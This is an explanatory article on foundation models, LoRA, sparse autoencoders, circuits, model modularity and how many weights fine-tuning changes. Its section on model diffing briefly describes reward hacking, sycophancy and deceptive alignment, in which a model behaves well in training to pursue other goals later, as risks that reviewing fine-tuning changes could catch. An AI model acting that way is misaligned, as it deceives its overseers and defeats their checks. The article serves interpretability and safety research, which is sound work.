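# Foundation models as shared bases: what fine-tuning changes and whether the base can be split into modules

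## What a shared base model is and how it is adapted

A foundation model is a machine-learning model that a developer trains once, at great cost, on very broad data, and that many people then adapt to particular uses. The best-known examples are the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, but some foundation models work with images, sound or several kinds of data together. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term in a Stanford University report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They defined it by the breadth of the training data and the range of "downstream" tasks (the jobs somebody wants done) to which people can adapt the model. They considered the term "general-purpose model" but rejected it because it didn't convey that the model still needs work before it is fit for most jobs.

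This breadth is practical because the training needs hardly any human labelling. In self-supervised learning, the correct answers come from the data itself. For example, software hides a word in a sentence and adjusts the model until it predicts the missing word well. BERT, a Google language model from 2018, learned this way, while GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, learned to predict the next word. Predicting the next word well across a large part of the internet's text takes grammar, facts, some arithmetic and some programming, and GPT-3 did passable work on many tasks for which nobody had trained it. One base can serve a summariser, a translator and a legal assistant because they need much of the same knowledge and skill.

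Sharing also saves money and energy. The most advanced bases cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build, and a typical adaptation costs far less. Bommasani and colleagues work through a hypothetical case in which training BERT once and adapting it to each task uses less total energy than training a new model from scratch for every task, once there are about 80 tasks. The number would be different for any current model, but the energy used to train the base would still be spread over many adaptations. However, every adapted model inherits the defects of its base. In a summary of their report, Bommasani and colleagues therefore compare foundation models to operating systems, since so much else runs on top of them.

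Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, is also slow and skilled work, and nobody has finished it for a large language model. The hope is that, if the shared base changes slowly and adaptation leaves most of its workings alone, researchers could interpret the base once and reuse the result for every version built on it.

A *base model* is a general-purpose model before a given adaptation, and a *fine-tuned version* is the result of training it further. The same model can be both. For example, Llama 3.2 3B exists in a form that is only pretrained and in an "Instruct" form that Meta has fine-tuned to follow instructions. If a company then trains the Instruct form on its own documents, the Instruct form is the base model for that adaptation.

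### Inside a transformer

A model's *weights*, or parameters, are the numbers it learns in training, which then stay fixed unless fine-tuning changes them. A model "with 8 billion parameters" is stored as a file of 8 billion numbers. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes from those weights while processing a particular input, so they change with each input.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and *Failure by Interference* (2025) describes how they turn text into a prediction. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A table of learned numbers, the embedding matrix, turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96), each with an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Finally, the unembedding matrix turns the vector at the last token into a score for every token in the vocabulary,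 and these scores yield probabilities for the next token.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this process in a way that later interpretability papers have widely taken over. They treat the running vector for each token as a *residual stream*. No layer replaces that vector. Each part of a layer computes something from the current vector r and adds the result back:

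r → r + attention(r), and then r → r + MLP(r)

Researchers say that a layer "reads from" the stream when it takes its input from there and "writes to" the stream when it adds its output.

Attention moves information between tokens. It has several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes how strongly the current token should draw on each earlier one, takes a weighted sum of the information at those positions, and writes the sum into the current token's stream. The MLP processes each token position separately, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains. It expands the vector into a larger set of numbers called neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, applies a simple nonlinear function to them, and compresses the result back to the width of the stream.

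Because each part adds its output to the vector, the final vector is the sum of the original embedding and every contribution. A researcher can therefore ask how much a given head or MLP added to a prediction. Real models have complications that this sketch leaves out, such as rescaling the vector before it enters each part. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists several of them but still keeps the additive picture as a useful schema.

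Elhage and colleagues calculate that, halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream by about 100 to 1, so many pieces of information must share the same space. Each layer reads the sum of everything written to the stream before it. Changing the weights of one early layer therefore changes the input to every later layer, including those whose own weights stay the same. Anyone who hopes to reuse an interpretation of the base model therefore can't tell from a count of unchanged weights alone whether the model still works the same way.

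### Ways of adapting a base

The method that requires the least computation is *prompting*, which changes none of the model's weights. The user puts the task into the input as an instruction, a few worked examples, or just a cue, such as "TL;DR" after an article to request a summary. Prompting is also the only option when a provider sells access to a model's outputs but keeps the weights to itself. Its weakness is that small differences in wording can affect the results. Bommasani and colleagues report that GPT-3's accuracy in classifying film reviews varied depending on whether a phrase about "her sentiment" or one about "my overall feeling" followed the review.

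*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model further on example answers that it should imitate. For each prompt x with a desired answer y, the training adjusts the weights to raise

Σ log P(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1)),

that is, the probability of each token of the answer, given the prompt and the tokens of the answer so far. In full SFT every weight in the model is open to change. The result is a complete second model, as large as the one it came from.

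*Reinforcement learning* (RL) trains the model on its own answers, so it needs no example answers. Each answer is scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The score can come from human raters, a second model trained to predict raters' preferences, or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Preference methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO) are similar, but they train on pairs of a better and a worse answer without a separate scoring step. Some papers count them as RL. Developers of chat models commonly apply SFT first, then RL or a preference method.

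SFT and RL differ in the training signal, which is a separate choice from which weights to train. Lightweight methods freeze the base and train a small number of additional weights. *Adapters*, in the original sense, are small MLPs inserted between the existing layers. They take little storage, but they add processing time because the computation has to pass through them one after another. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, measured this delay on GPT-2 medium, a small language model from OpenAI. For a single short input, two adapter designs raised the processing time from 19.8 milliseconds to 23.9 and 25.8. With 32 longer inputs at once, the increase was only 2 or 3%, because the hardware was already busy. Other methods leave the layers unchanged and train a "soft prompt", a set of vectors that don't correspond to actual words and are placed before the input.

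### LoRA

The answer that Hu and colleagues gave to the delay was low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which adds nothing to the depth of the model. Take a weight matrix W from the base. LoRA freezes it and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4096 rows and 4096 columns, it holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B has 4096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4096 columns. Together they hold 2 × 16 × 4096 = 131,072 weights, or 0.78% as many as W. Their product BA is a full 4096 × 4096 matrix and can in principle alter every entry of W. The rank limits how varied the change can be, because BA's correction for any input lies in the same 16-dimensional subspace of the 4096-dimensional output space. In practice, the engineer also multiplies BA by a constant, α/r, where r is the rank and α is a setting chosen beforehand.

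Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so their product is zero and the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the base, then gradually moves away from it. *BaLoRA* (2026) still describes the same starting point. After training, an engineer can compute W + BA once and store the sum, and the model then runs as fast as the base did. Subtracting BA recovers the base. Keeping BA separate from W makes the model run more slowly, but lets one machine apply different adapters to different users' requests.

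LoRA adapters take much less storage than full fine-tuned copies. In the usual 16-bit format each weight takes two bytes, so a model with 8 billion weights takes 16 GB, and 100 fully fine-tuned copies take 1.6 TB. At the ratio above, 0.78% of the whole model, a LoRA adapter takes 125 MB, so 100 adapters and a single copy of the base take about 28.5 GB. Hu and colleagues reduced storage by a larger factor with GPT-3. They adapted only two of the matrices in each attention part, at rank 4, and cut the file for one adaptation from 350 GB to 35 MB. A hundred adapted models then need 354 GB, compared with 35 TB for full copies.

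LoRA performs well on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Hu and colleagues report an average score of 87.2 for a LoRA version of RoBERTa base, a model of 125 million weights, with 0.3 million trained weights. Full fine-tuning had scored 86.4 in earlier work. RoBERTa base is small and the GLUE tasks are fairly easy by present standards, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that harder tasks call for more trainable weights. Still, people use LoRA for demanding work. *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024) describes adapting Meta's LLaMA-2-13B to write clinical notes, using LoRA at rank 8 in every phase of training.

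LoRA is attractive for reuse because it leaves the base untouched in one file and stores the whole change in another. Researchers disagree about how much of a model's weights each fine-tuning method changes, and about whether that share is a useful guide to the model's behaviour.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

To tell whether a base model's workings survive adaptation, researchers need units for describing them. Single neurons are a poor choice because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers more commonly use *features*, which are directions in activation space that they take to stand for concepts. When the activation vector has a large component along one of these directions, they infer that the corresponding concept is present in the input. *From Approximation to Emergence* distinguishes heads and neurons, which are parts of the architecture, from features,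 which are hypotheses about the variables a model uses.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature from earlier work that is active at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "active on the word *stop*" is far too broad, but it still scored well on an automatic test, because the score depended mostly on whether an explanation covered the cases where the feature was active and barely fell if it covered others too.

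A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a tool for finding such directions. It is a small, separately trained network that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. In the TopK variant, which Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used, the encoder and decoder are

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

*How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) describes the SAE as picking K vectors out of n and reconstructing the input as their weighted sum. The encoder matrix W_enc computes a score for each of the n dictionary entries, and TopK keeps the K largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by the corresponding column of W_dec, which is the feature's direction, and adds the results. b_pre is a learned offset. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖².

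In a toy example with made-up numbers, activations have two dimensions, the offset is zero, and the dictionary holds the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). K = 1, and the encoder scores each direction by how far x extends along it. For x = (3, 4), the scores are 3, 4 and 5. TopK keeps the 5, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), so a single feature reconstructs the activation exactly. For x = (4, 3), the scores are 4, 3 and 4.8. The SAE again keeps the third direction but returns (2.88, 3.84), with a squared error of 1.96, because no direction in the dictionary points along (4, 3).

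Real SAEs also lose information. The largest one that Gao and colleagues trained had 16 million features and reconstructed GPT-4's residual stream activations five sixths of the way up the network. When they replaced the real activations with these reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute, so the features miss a good deal of what GPT-4 does.

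*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes work that found millions of features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, including some related to sycophancy and deception. Outside researchers can do the same for open models, as *Llama Scope* (2024) did for Llama-3.1-8B. But an SAE's dictionary is fitted to one model's activations, so it can't be assumed to work on a fine-tuned version, and if it does, that is a finding about the fine-tuning.

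### Circuits

Features describe what is present in an activation. A *circuit* is the subset of a model's components, with the connections between them, that carries out a given task, from input to output. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) likens a circuit to a path through a graph and notes that the specifics vary with the context.

The clearest small examples come from toy transformers with one attention layer and no MLPs. Elhage and colleagues split each head in these models into two tables, with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The query-key table, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, gives how strongly one token draws on another. The output-value table, W_U W_OV W_E, gives the effect of a token on the next-token scores once a head draws on it. (W_E and W_U are the embedding and unembedding matrices; W_QK and W_OV are each the product of two of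 the head's own weight matrices.) If a text mentions a violin and later reaches the word "the", the head may use the earlier word to predict the next one. It makes "bow" more likely if the first table has a high entry for "the" drawing on "violin" and the second has a high entry for "violin" raising "bow". Together these entries form a complete circuit that can be read directly from the weights.

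Nobody can read circuits off larger models like this, so researchers find them by intervention. They run the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one, such as the same sum with one digit changed. Then they copy a single component's activation from the corrupted run into the clean run and measure how much the answer changes. Components that change it a lot are included in the circuit. Testing each component this way is slow, so most large studies use faster approximations.

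### Three meanings of "module"

If researchers could split a base into modules, they could interpret each module separately and check which ones each adaptation had changed. But the word "module" covers three kinds of independence. A part is independent *in training* if researchers can train it while the rest stays fixed. It is independent *in use* if it does something useful when it runs without the rest. It is independent *in analysis* if researchers can explain what it does without also explaining the rest.

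Separate teams can independently train LoRA adapters on the same frozen base and swap one for another, but an adapter does nothing without that base. The matrix product BA is a correction to the weight matrix W, and its effect on the output depends on all the frozen layers around it.

CLIP, an OpenAI model that relates pictures to text, has parts that can be used separately even though they were trained together. Its image encoder and text encoder learn jointly, so that a picture and its caption end up with similar vectors. After training, anyone can run the image encoder by itself, for instance to sort photographs by similarity. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, a router sends each token to a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. Developers usually train the router and experts jointly, although diagrams of these models make them look similarly modular.

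The heads in the one-layer toy model were trained together, but each contributes its own term to a sum, so a researcher can study that term in isolation. The evidence suggests that circuits in real models are harder to separate. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions, from five open models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. At the level of whole heads and MLP blocks, the circuits were stable within a task. With one common extraction method, a median of 89% of the circuit for a single example belonged to the circuit for the task as a whole. But the circuits were not specific to their tasks. Switching off a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off another task's circuit, because the circuits consisted largely of the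 same MLP blocks. A second extraction method gave a larger but still small gap of 5.4 points.

Li and Subramani found the opposite at the level of single neurons. Switching off a task's own neurons harmed performance on that task far more than switching off another task's neurons, but hardly any neurons recurred from one example to the next, with median recurrence falling from 89% to 4%. The choice of method also matters a great deal. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped less than the circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks.

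These results bear on a question that Bommasani and colleagues left open in 2021: whether a foundation model is better understood as one model that applies a stock of general mechanisms everywhere, or as many models stored in the same set of weights. If it is one model, an explanation of how it does addition should also help explain how it does other tasks; otherwise, each task needs its own study. The models that Li and Subramani examined each look like one model at the level of whole blocks, but more like many at the level of neurons.

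## Four views on interpreting a base model and its fine-tuned versions

Researchers disagree about how much of what they learn about a base model also applies to its fine-tuned versions. Some plan to study the base once and then review only what fine-tuning changed. Others treat each fine-tuned version as a new model that needs its own study. A third group would build the base from modules from the start, and a fourth believes that an ordinary trained model already contains separable parts that researchers need to find. These views overlap, and a single paper can support two of them.

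### Study the base once, then review the changes

The case for this plan has five premises:

1. Many fine-tuned versions share one base, so an explanation of the base is useful for all of them.
2. Fine-tuned versions tend to inherit the flaws of their base, so a researcher who finds a flaw there has probably found it in every version.
3. Fine-tuning is small compared with pretraining and mostly adjusts what the base can already do.
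4. A small change takes less work to understand than a whole model.
5. Many behaviours that worry safety researchers arise during fine-tuning, so the change is a good place to look for them.

The premises about sharing and inheritance come from Bommasani and colleagues, who use the word *homogenisation* for AI developers' growing reliance on the same few methods and models. With machine learning, one learning algorithm could serve many applications. With deep learning, many applications came to share an architecture, and with foundation models they share the trained model itself. In 2021 almost all of the best language systems were adaptations of a handful of bases such as BERT and T5. An improvement to one of these bases could benefit everything built on it, but a bias could spread in the same way. Bommasani and colleagues compare a flawed base to a badly manufactured part that goes into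 many cars or airplanes. They meant this mainly as a warning, but an explanation of the base is also more valuable when many systems share it.

Suppose explaining a base model takes C months of work and reviewing each fine-tuned version takes d months. The total for n versions is C + nd months, compared with nC if researchers study every version from scratch. With made-up figures of C = 100, d = 5 and n = 40, that is 300 months instead of 4,000. The saving depends on d being much smaller than C.

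Programmers rarely reread a whole program before releasing an update. They read the *diff*, a list of the lines that changed. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a preliminary research note from Anthropic, suggests reviewing a model's safety in the same way, by concentrating on how it differs from one already deployed. The note traces "model diffing" to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018, which included Chris Olah, one of the note's co-authors. It also records that Olah presented the idea as a safety strategy at a workshop in Iceland in 2019.

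In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019) gives his own interpretation of Olah's thinking. He writes that the Clarity team wanted to compare models in terms of high-level concepts, because a raw list of changed weights would be unreadable. According to Hubinger, Olah also believed that researchers could in principle translate a whole neural network into code that people can follow, though the code might be as long as the Linux kernel. Anyone who hopes to explain a base model completely needs to believe something similar. The software comparison assumes less, because a company could trust its deployed model on its record and review only what differs in its successor.

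Supporters have several reasons to expect a small change. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) cites earlier research in which fine-tuning mainly modulated existing capabilities and left models very close to their pretrained weights. *Diff Mining* (2026) hypothesises that the changes are subtle and mostly reweight or refocus existing behaviours, because fine-tuning typically takes a small share of computation. *Model diffing*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, makes the stronger claim that most parameters don't change at all, so researchers can use more computationally intensive methods on the difference than on the full model. However, a model can stay close to its base even if every weight changes, for example by a thousandth of its value.

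*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a post by model-diffing researchers, associates fine-tuning with reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task), sycophancy and deceptive alignment (behaving well in training to pursue other goals later). It opens with the question of whether model diffing could have stopped OpenAI from releasing an "absurdly sycophantic" update. The researchers acknowledge that base models can probably behave in these ways too, but expect fine-tuning to change how often models do so and what triggers it. Lindsey and colleagues add that many theoretical arguments suggest fine-tuned models are more dangerous, especially after RL.

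Supporters also acknowledge limits. A feature found in a fine-tuned version may not come from the fine-tuning, a problem that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists among the challenges of model diffing. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the base's features become less suitable for describing the differences as fine-tuning takes up a larger share of the total computation. Researchers therefore have to recheck the premise that fine-tuning is small whenever developers change how they train.

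### Treat every fine-tuned version as a new object

People who doubt that explanations carry over can argue as follows:

1. Full SFT and RL can alter every weight in a model, and they score only its outputs. They give the model no reward for keeping its internal workings as they were.
2. A label such as "this direction stands for elephants" is a finding about one particular set of weights.
3. A small change to the weights can make the label false, and the tool that produced the label may give no sign of it.
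4. Researchers therefore can't know which labels have failed until they examine the fine-tuned version itself.

Software diffs have a similar weakness. If a programmer changes a function, every line that calls it may behave differently, even though those lines are unchanged. The residual stream links the layers of a transformer in a similar way, so a change to one layer can affect what later layers compute even if their weights stay the same.

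Adam Newgas gave an example of a label going wrong in an online discussion of a thought experiment by the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq. Bushnaq had imagined a language model that represents a thousand animal features, such as "elephant" and "parrot", in a space of only fifty dimensions. The dimensions correspond to attributes such as size and furriness, so each animal is also a particular combination of attributes. Some circuits read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants. Others read a single attribute, such as furriness, to infer that an animal could be a problem for people with allergies.

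Bushnaq wanted to show that no single dictionary of features can describe both kinds of circuit neatly. The activation equals a weighted sum of the animal features and also a weighted sum of the attribute features, so a dictionary that included both with their natural weights would count everything twice. His argument didn't concern fine-tuning. Another commenter objected that such a model doesn't represent an elephant separately from its attributes. Newgas agreed and used fine-tuning to explain why that matters.

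He gave the example of fine-tuning the model on whether animals' names are worth a lot of points in Scrabble. The model could fit one more feature into the space, and its existing circuits would work much as before. A circuit that stores the fact that elephants are afraid of mice would still test for "grey and big and mammal", since the new training data contains nothing about animals' fears. But circuits that form during fine-tuning would test for "grey and big and mammal and high-scoring in Scrabble". An interpretability tool that had labelled the old combination "elephant" would no longer describe the model well.

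An example with invented numbers shows how the two circuits can respond differently. Let grey, big, mammal and high-scoring be four perpendicular directions of length 1. The old circuit reads the direction (grey + big + mammal)/√3, and the new one reads (grey + big + mammal + high-scoring)/2. The cosine between these directions is 0.87, so an imprecise tool might label both "elephant". After fine-tuning, the activation for an elephant is grey + big + mammal + high-scoring, which gives 1.73 in the old circuit and 2 in the new one. The activation for a grey, big mammal with a low-scoring name is grey + big + mammal, which still gives 1.73 in the old circuit but only 1.5 in the new one. If both circuits respond to values above 1.6, the old circuit responds to both animals and the new one only to the elephant.

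Bushnaq replied that this was a good example of something to watch out for, and that a good tool should show two circuits reading related but distinct features, rather than treat the two directions as the same feature. But he denied that the problem was peculiar to his thought experiment. Fine-tuning could also slightly shift a model's separate direction for "elephant", for example to reduce interference from newly learned features nearby. A new circuit would then read the shifted direction while an old one still read the original. One might expect the old circuit to adjust too, since that would improve the model's predictions, but Bushnaq pointed out that the same was true in Newgas's case.

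Newgas had seen a difference between the cases because, if the model has a notion of an elephant apart from its attributes, both circuits at least refer to that shared notion. Bushnaq didn't think it mattered whether the discrepancy had a meaning like "high-scoring", so long as the tool was precise enough to measure its size. His reply extends the problem to ordinary models but makes it more manageable, because researchers can correct for a shift they can measure. Both men were reasoning about an imagined model, so their exchange shows that labels can fail in this way but not how often they do.

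Lindsey and colleagues report something similar in a real model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. For a few thousand of the features it shared with its base, the directions in the two models were nearly unrelated or opposed. They suspect the fine-tuned version uses these concepts in a new way but didn't investigate further.

*Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) makes a related criticism of methods that analyse a model before SFT to decide which parts to train. On the open model Mistral-7B, the circuits these methods predicted still reflected the starting weights, and the paper concludes that such methods cannot predict how mechanisms will shift. The paper's own method predicted circuits closer to those of the fully fine-tuned version. If that result holds more widely, a fine-tuned version may be a new object and still be partly predictable from the base.

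### Build the base from modules

Both of the positions so far take the base as they find it. A developer could instead design it so that a change in one place stays there. The argument is:

1. Engineers keep other complex systems understandable by dividing them into modules with limited connections.
2. A developer can impose a division of this kind on a foundation model.
3. If the modules are independent enough, replacing one leaves the explanations of the others valid.
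4. A modular model can perform about as well as an ordinary one, so developers would be willing to use it.

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make the general case for building models from modules in *Configurable Foundation Models*. They call a functional part of a model a "brick", which can be anything from a single neuron to an entire model inside a larger system. They say good modules are independent of one another, specific to a function, and easy to combine. They point to software, where modules reduce a program's complexity and let programmers reuse code, and to cars and electrical appliances, which manufacturers build from separate components.

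Xiao and colleagues propose splitting models into modules, which they call bricks, for largely practical reasons. Phones and personal computers have too little computing power for a huge model, and most requests need only a fraction of the knowledge stored in one. Knowledge from different fields can also conflict when it is stored in the same weights, and facts go out of date. In a configurable model, software would select the bricks that a request needs, and developers would update or add bricks without retraining the rest. The benefits Xiao and colleagues expect are efficiency, reusability, traceability, sustainability and distributed computation. Reusability and traceability matter most for interpretation, because researchers could apply their explanation of a brick wherever it was used and trace a behaviour to the brick that produced it.

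Some of these bricks already exist. Xiao and colleagues count LoRA adapters as *customised bricks*, along with add-ons that supply a model with facts from a document or let it process images. They even describe fine-tuning in general as making customised bricks, because its changes tend to have low rank and so fit into a small number of additional weights. On this description, reviewing an adapter means inspecting a module.

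A mixture-of-experts base model is divided into modules by design. Xiao and colleagues regard each expert as a distinct, specialised brick and report that such models can match conventional ones. Projects such as EMO and FlexOlmo go further and build a language model from separate experts.

Keeping explanations valid requires more of a modular design than saving computation does. A developer can make modules independent in training by training them separately, but researchers still have to find out whether the modules can be analyzed independently. A division that saves computation may not match the concepts people would use to explain the model. Supporters can answer that even imperfect boundaries chosen in advance give researchers a starting point, and that developers can choose those boundaries with interpretation in mind.

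### Find the parts that ordinary training produces

Developers may not need to design the parts at all. Some researchers believe that they form during ordinary training:

1. Pretraining makes different weights specialise in different functions, although nobody designs the division.
2. A model uses only a small share of these parts on any one input.
3. The same part does the same job on many inputs, so an explanation of it is worth keeping.
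4. Researchers can find the parts if they look for the right kind of unit.

Xiao and colleagues also support this position. They call the parts *emergent bricks*, meaning weights that start out random and gradually take on particular functions. They review studies that found separate groups of weights for meaning, factual knowledge and specific tasks, and parts of multilingual models that work the same way for every language. Other studies traced single facts, such as Beijing being the capital of China, to individual neurons. In their own analysis of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, they found that neurons in the MLPs specialise and fall into functional groups. Both are fairly small open models that developers had already fine-tuned to follow instructions, so the analysis doesn't establish the same result for the largest models or for purely pretrained ones.

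Li and Subramani's results are hard to reconcile with this view, because the whole blocks they studied served several tasks and the neurons hardly recurred from one example to the next. Its supporters can reply that heads, blocks and neurons are the wrong units. Bushnaq drew a similar lesson from his example of imagined animals. He suggested splitting the weights into simple circuits first and inferring the features from the directions those circuits read and write, instead of fitting a dictionary to the activations and then looking for circuits. In his example, this would reveal both the animals and their attributes. Parameter decomposition is an attempt to do this with real models.

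Such a method would be appealing in practice because researchers could apply it to existing models. They wouldn't have to persuade a developer to change its training methods or accept worse performance.

### Where the views are compatible

Xiao and colleagues expect a model to have both emergent bricks from pretraining and customised bricks from later training, and they list the relation between the two as an open problem. Separable parts would also make changes easier to review, because a diff could name a few altered parts instead of listing billions of altered numbers.

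An informal proposal from an online discussion of AI safety combines reviewing changes with deliberate design. Developers would freeze a model's internal weights before *post-training*, the SFT and RL that follow pretraining. Researchers could then worry much less about those internals when they study the finished model. The proposal relies on a guess that performance would drop only slightly, which is plausible if post-training would have changed the internals little anyway.

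What freezing layers preserves depends on where the trainable layers are. The base can be written as h(f(g(x))), where g is the early layers, f the frozen middle layers and h the late layers. If post-training changes only h, every activation up to the end of f stays exactly the same for a given text. A feature there still activates on the same text, though the later layers may use it differently. If post-training also changes g, the middle layers compute the same function on different inputs, so the labels given to their features in the base need testing again. LoRA freezes the original weights W, but the layers it adapts can still compute a different function because the model runs on W + BA, where BA is the trained update.

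People who would reuse explanations and people who distrust them could agree to treat each label from the base as a hypothesis and test it on the fine-tuned version. They would then disagree about how long the retesting takes. If it takes t months per version, the total becomes C + n(t + d). With the earlier figures and t = 10, the total is 700 months, far below 4,000. At t = 80 it is 3,500 months, and most of the time saved is lost.

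What divides the four views is therefore a set of factual questions:

- How many weights does fine-tuning change, by how much, and does the number indicate how differently the model works?
- Do the base's features keep their meaning after fine-tuning, so that researchers can reuse an SAE trained on the base along with its labels?
- Do circuits stay in the same components, or do new ones form beside them as in the elephant example?
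- Can researchers read the change by itself, for instance with crosscoders, or do they first have to understand most of the base?
- Can developers build a base from separate experts without losing much performance, and does each expert have a job that a person can describe?
- Does an ordinary model contain parts that do the same job across many inputs, and do different methods find the same ones?
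- How many versions do people build on a base before its developer replaces it, and how much of the explanation carries over to the replacement?

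## How many weights fine-tuning changes, and whether the number matters

Some supporters of reviewing only the changes claim that fine-tuning leaves most weights unchanged, and sceptics answer that full fine-tuning can alter all of them. When a developer publishes a model's weights from before and after a stage of training, anyone can compare the two files and count the weights that changed. These comparisons show that ordinary SFT changes nearly every weight, while many RL runs leave more than half of the stored weights exactly as they were. It is much less clear whether this count measures how much the model's workings have changed.

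### Counting the changed weights

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, define *update sparsity* as

sparsity = 1 − ‖θ¹ − θ⁰‖₀ / n,

where θ⁰ and θ¹ are the weights before and after training, n is the number of weights, and ‖·‖₀ counts the entries that aren't zero. A sparsity of 80% means that four weights in five stayed the same. They treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 10⁻⁵, or 0.00001.

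Mukherjee and colleagues examined ten published RL models and found that between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed the same. They count DPO and three other preference methods as RL. Most of the models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, but the pattern also held for larger ones. DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open model, and 95.2% in the 70-billion-parameter version. RL left 86.0% unchanged in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a far larger model that DeepSeek trained for over 8,000 steps from a base that had only been pretrained. In the SFT stages the researchers examined, only 6% to 15% of the weights stayed the same.

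The changes were spread across the layers, with nearly every matrix having a similar share. Only the layer-normalisation weights, which help rescale vectors inside the model, hardly changed. The updates also had nearly full rank, where rank is the number of independent directions a matrix's outputs can take. In the four models tested, the average update reached 99.2% to 99.8% of the highest possible rank. So although RL changed a minority of the weights, those changes together could affect almost any direction.

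Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether the unchanged weights had mattered to the training. After a full training run, they noted which weights had changed, returned to the starting model, and repeated the run with the same data and settings, updating only those weights. They did this with DPO and with PRIME, an RL method that also rewards the intermediate steps of an answer. The restricted runs did at least as well as the full ones. On MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the PRIME model scored 72.2% after the restricted run and 69.8% after the full run.

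The restricted and full runs also ended with similar weights. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁵, they agreed on 94.0% of the weights for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. At 10⁻⁴, they agreed on all of them, but this is weaker evidence of similarity because many of the changed weights may have moved less than that in total. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which is typical for RL, the usual optimiser moves a weight by roughly 10⁻⁶ per step, so a weight would need about a hundred steps in the same direction to get 10⁻⁴ away from its starting value.

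### Changes too small to store

The count also depends on how precisely the computer stores each weight. Developers usually publish weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps two or three significant decimal digits. Between 2^e and 2^(e+1), neighbouring bfloat16 values are 2^(e−7) apart. A weight of about 0.02 falls between 2⁻⁶ and 2⁻⁵, so the nearest values it could change to are 2⁻¹³, or about 0.00012, away.

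One of the available values is 0.02002, and the next is 0.02014. If training adds 0.00005 to a weight of 0.02002, the result is still closer to the old value and rounds back to it, so the saved weight doesn't change. If training adds 0.00007, the result rounds up to 0.02014, so the saved weight changes by more than training added.

Training software typically keeps a 32-bit copy of each weight, in which small updates can add up, and rounds it to bfloat16 whenever the model runs. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) measured the effect of this rounding in five open models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. At each RL step, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient (the slope that the optimiser follows when it moves a weight), yet about 99% had the same bfloat16 value after the step as before.

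They estimate that a step has to exceed roughly |w|/256 to change the stored value of a weight w. At their learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, a weight of 0.02 would need about 20 steps in the same direction. Some weights move that far over a whole run, so comparing the first and last files shows more changes than comparing neighbouring steps. SFT typically uses higher learning rates, so more of its changes survive rounding. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) likewise reports that in RL nearly every weight changes in the 32-bit copy, while about 99% keep their bfloat16 value.

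*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) tested the rounding explanation by repeating its training in 32-bit precision. The resulting models performed identically, but the sparsity disappeared. In those runs, at least, RL had been producing updates to all the weights, and rounding in the lower-precision format had hidden most of them.

Rounding also makes a fixed tolerance of 10⁻⁵ unreliable. For weights smaller than about 0.002, neighbouring bfloat16 values are less than 10⁻⁵ apart, so a test with that tolerance can miss stored changes. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002, which the test counts as unchanged even though the weight has moved past more than a hundred available values. They instead used a tolerance proportional to the weight's size, which amounts to checking whether the stored bits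 are identical.

By this test, between 36% and 92% of the weights stayed the same after RL, and between 0.6% and 18.8% after SFT. The gap remained between two models that other researchers had trained on mathematics from the same base, Qwen3-14B-Base, with 68.3% of the weights unchanged after RL and 18.8% after SFT. Most of the models Zhu and colleagues tested were not in the earlier study, so the stricter test alone doesn't explain the lower figures for RL.

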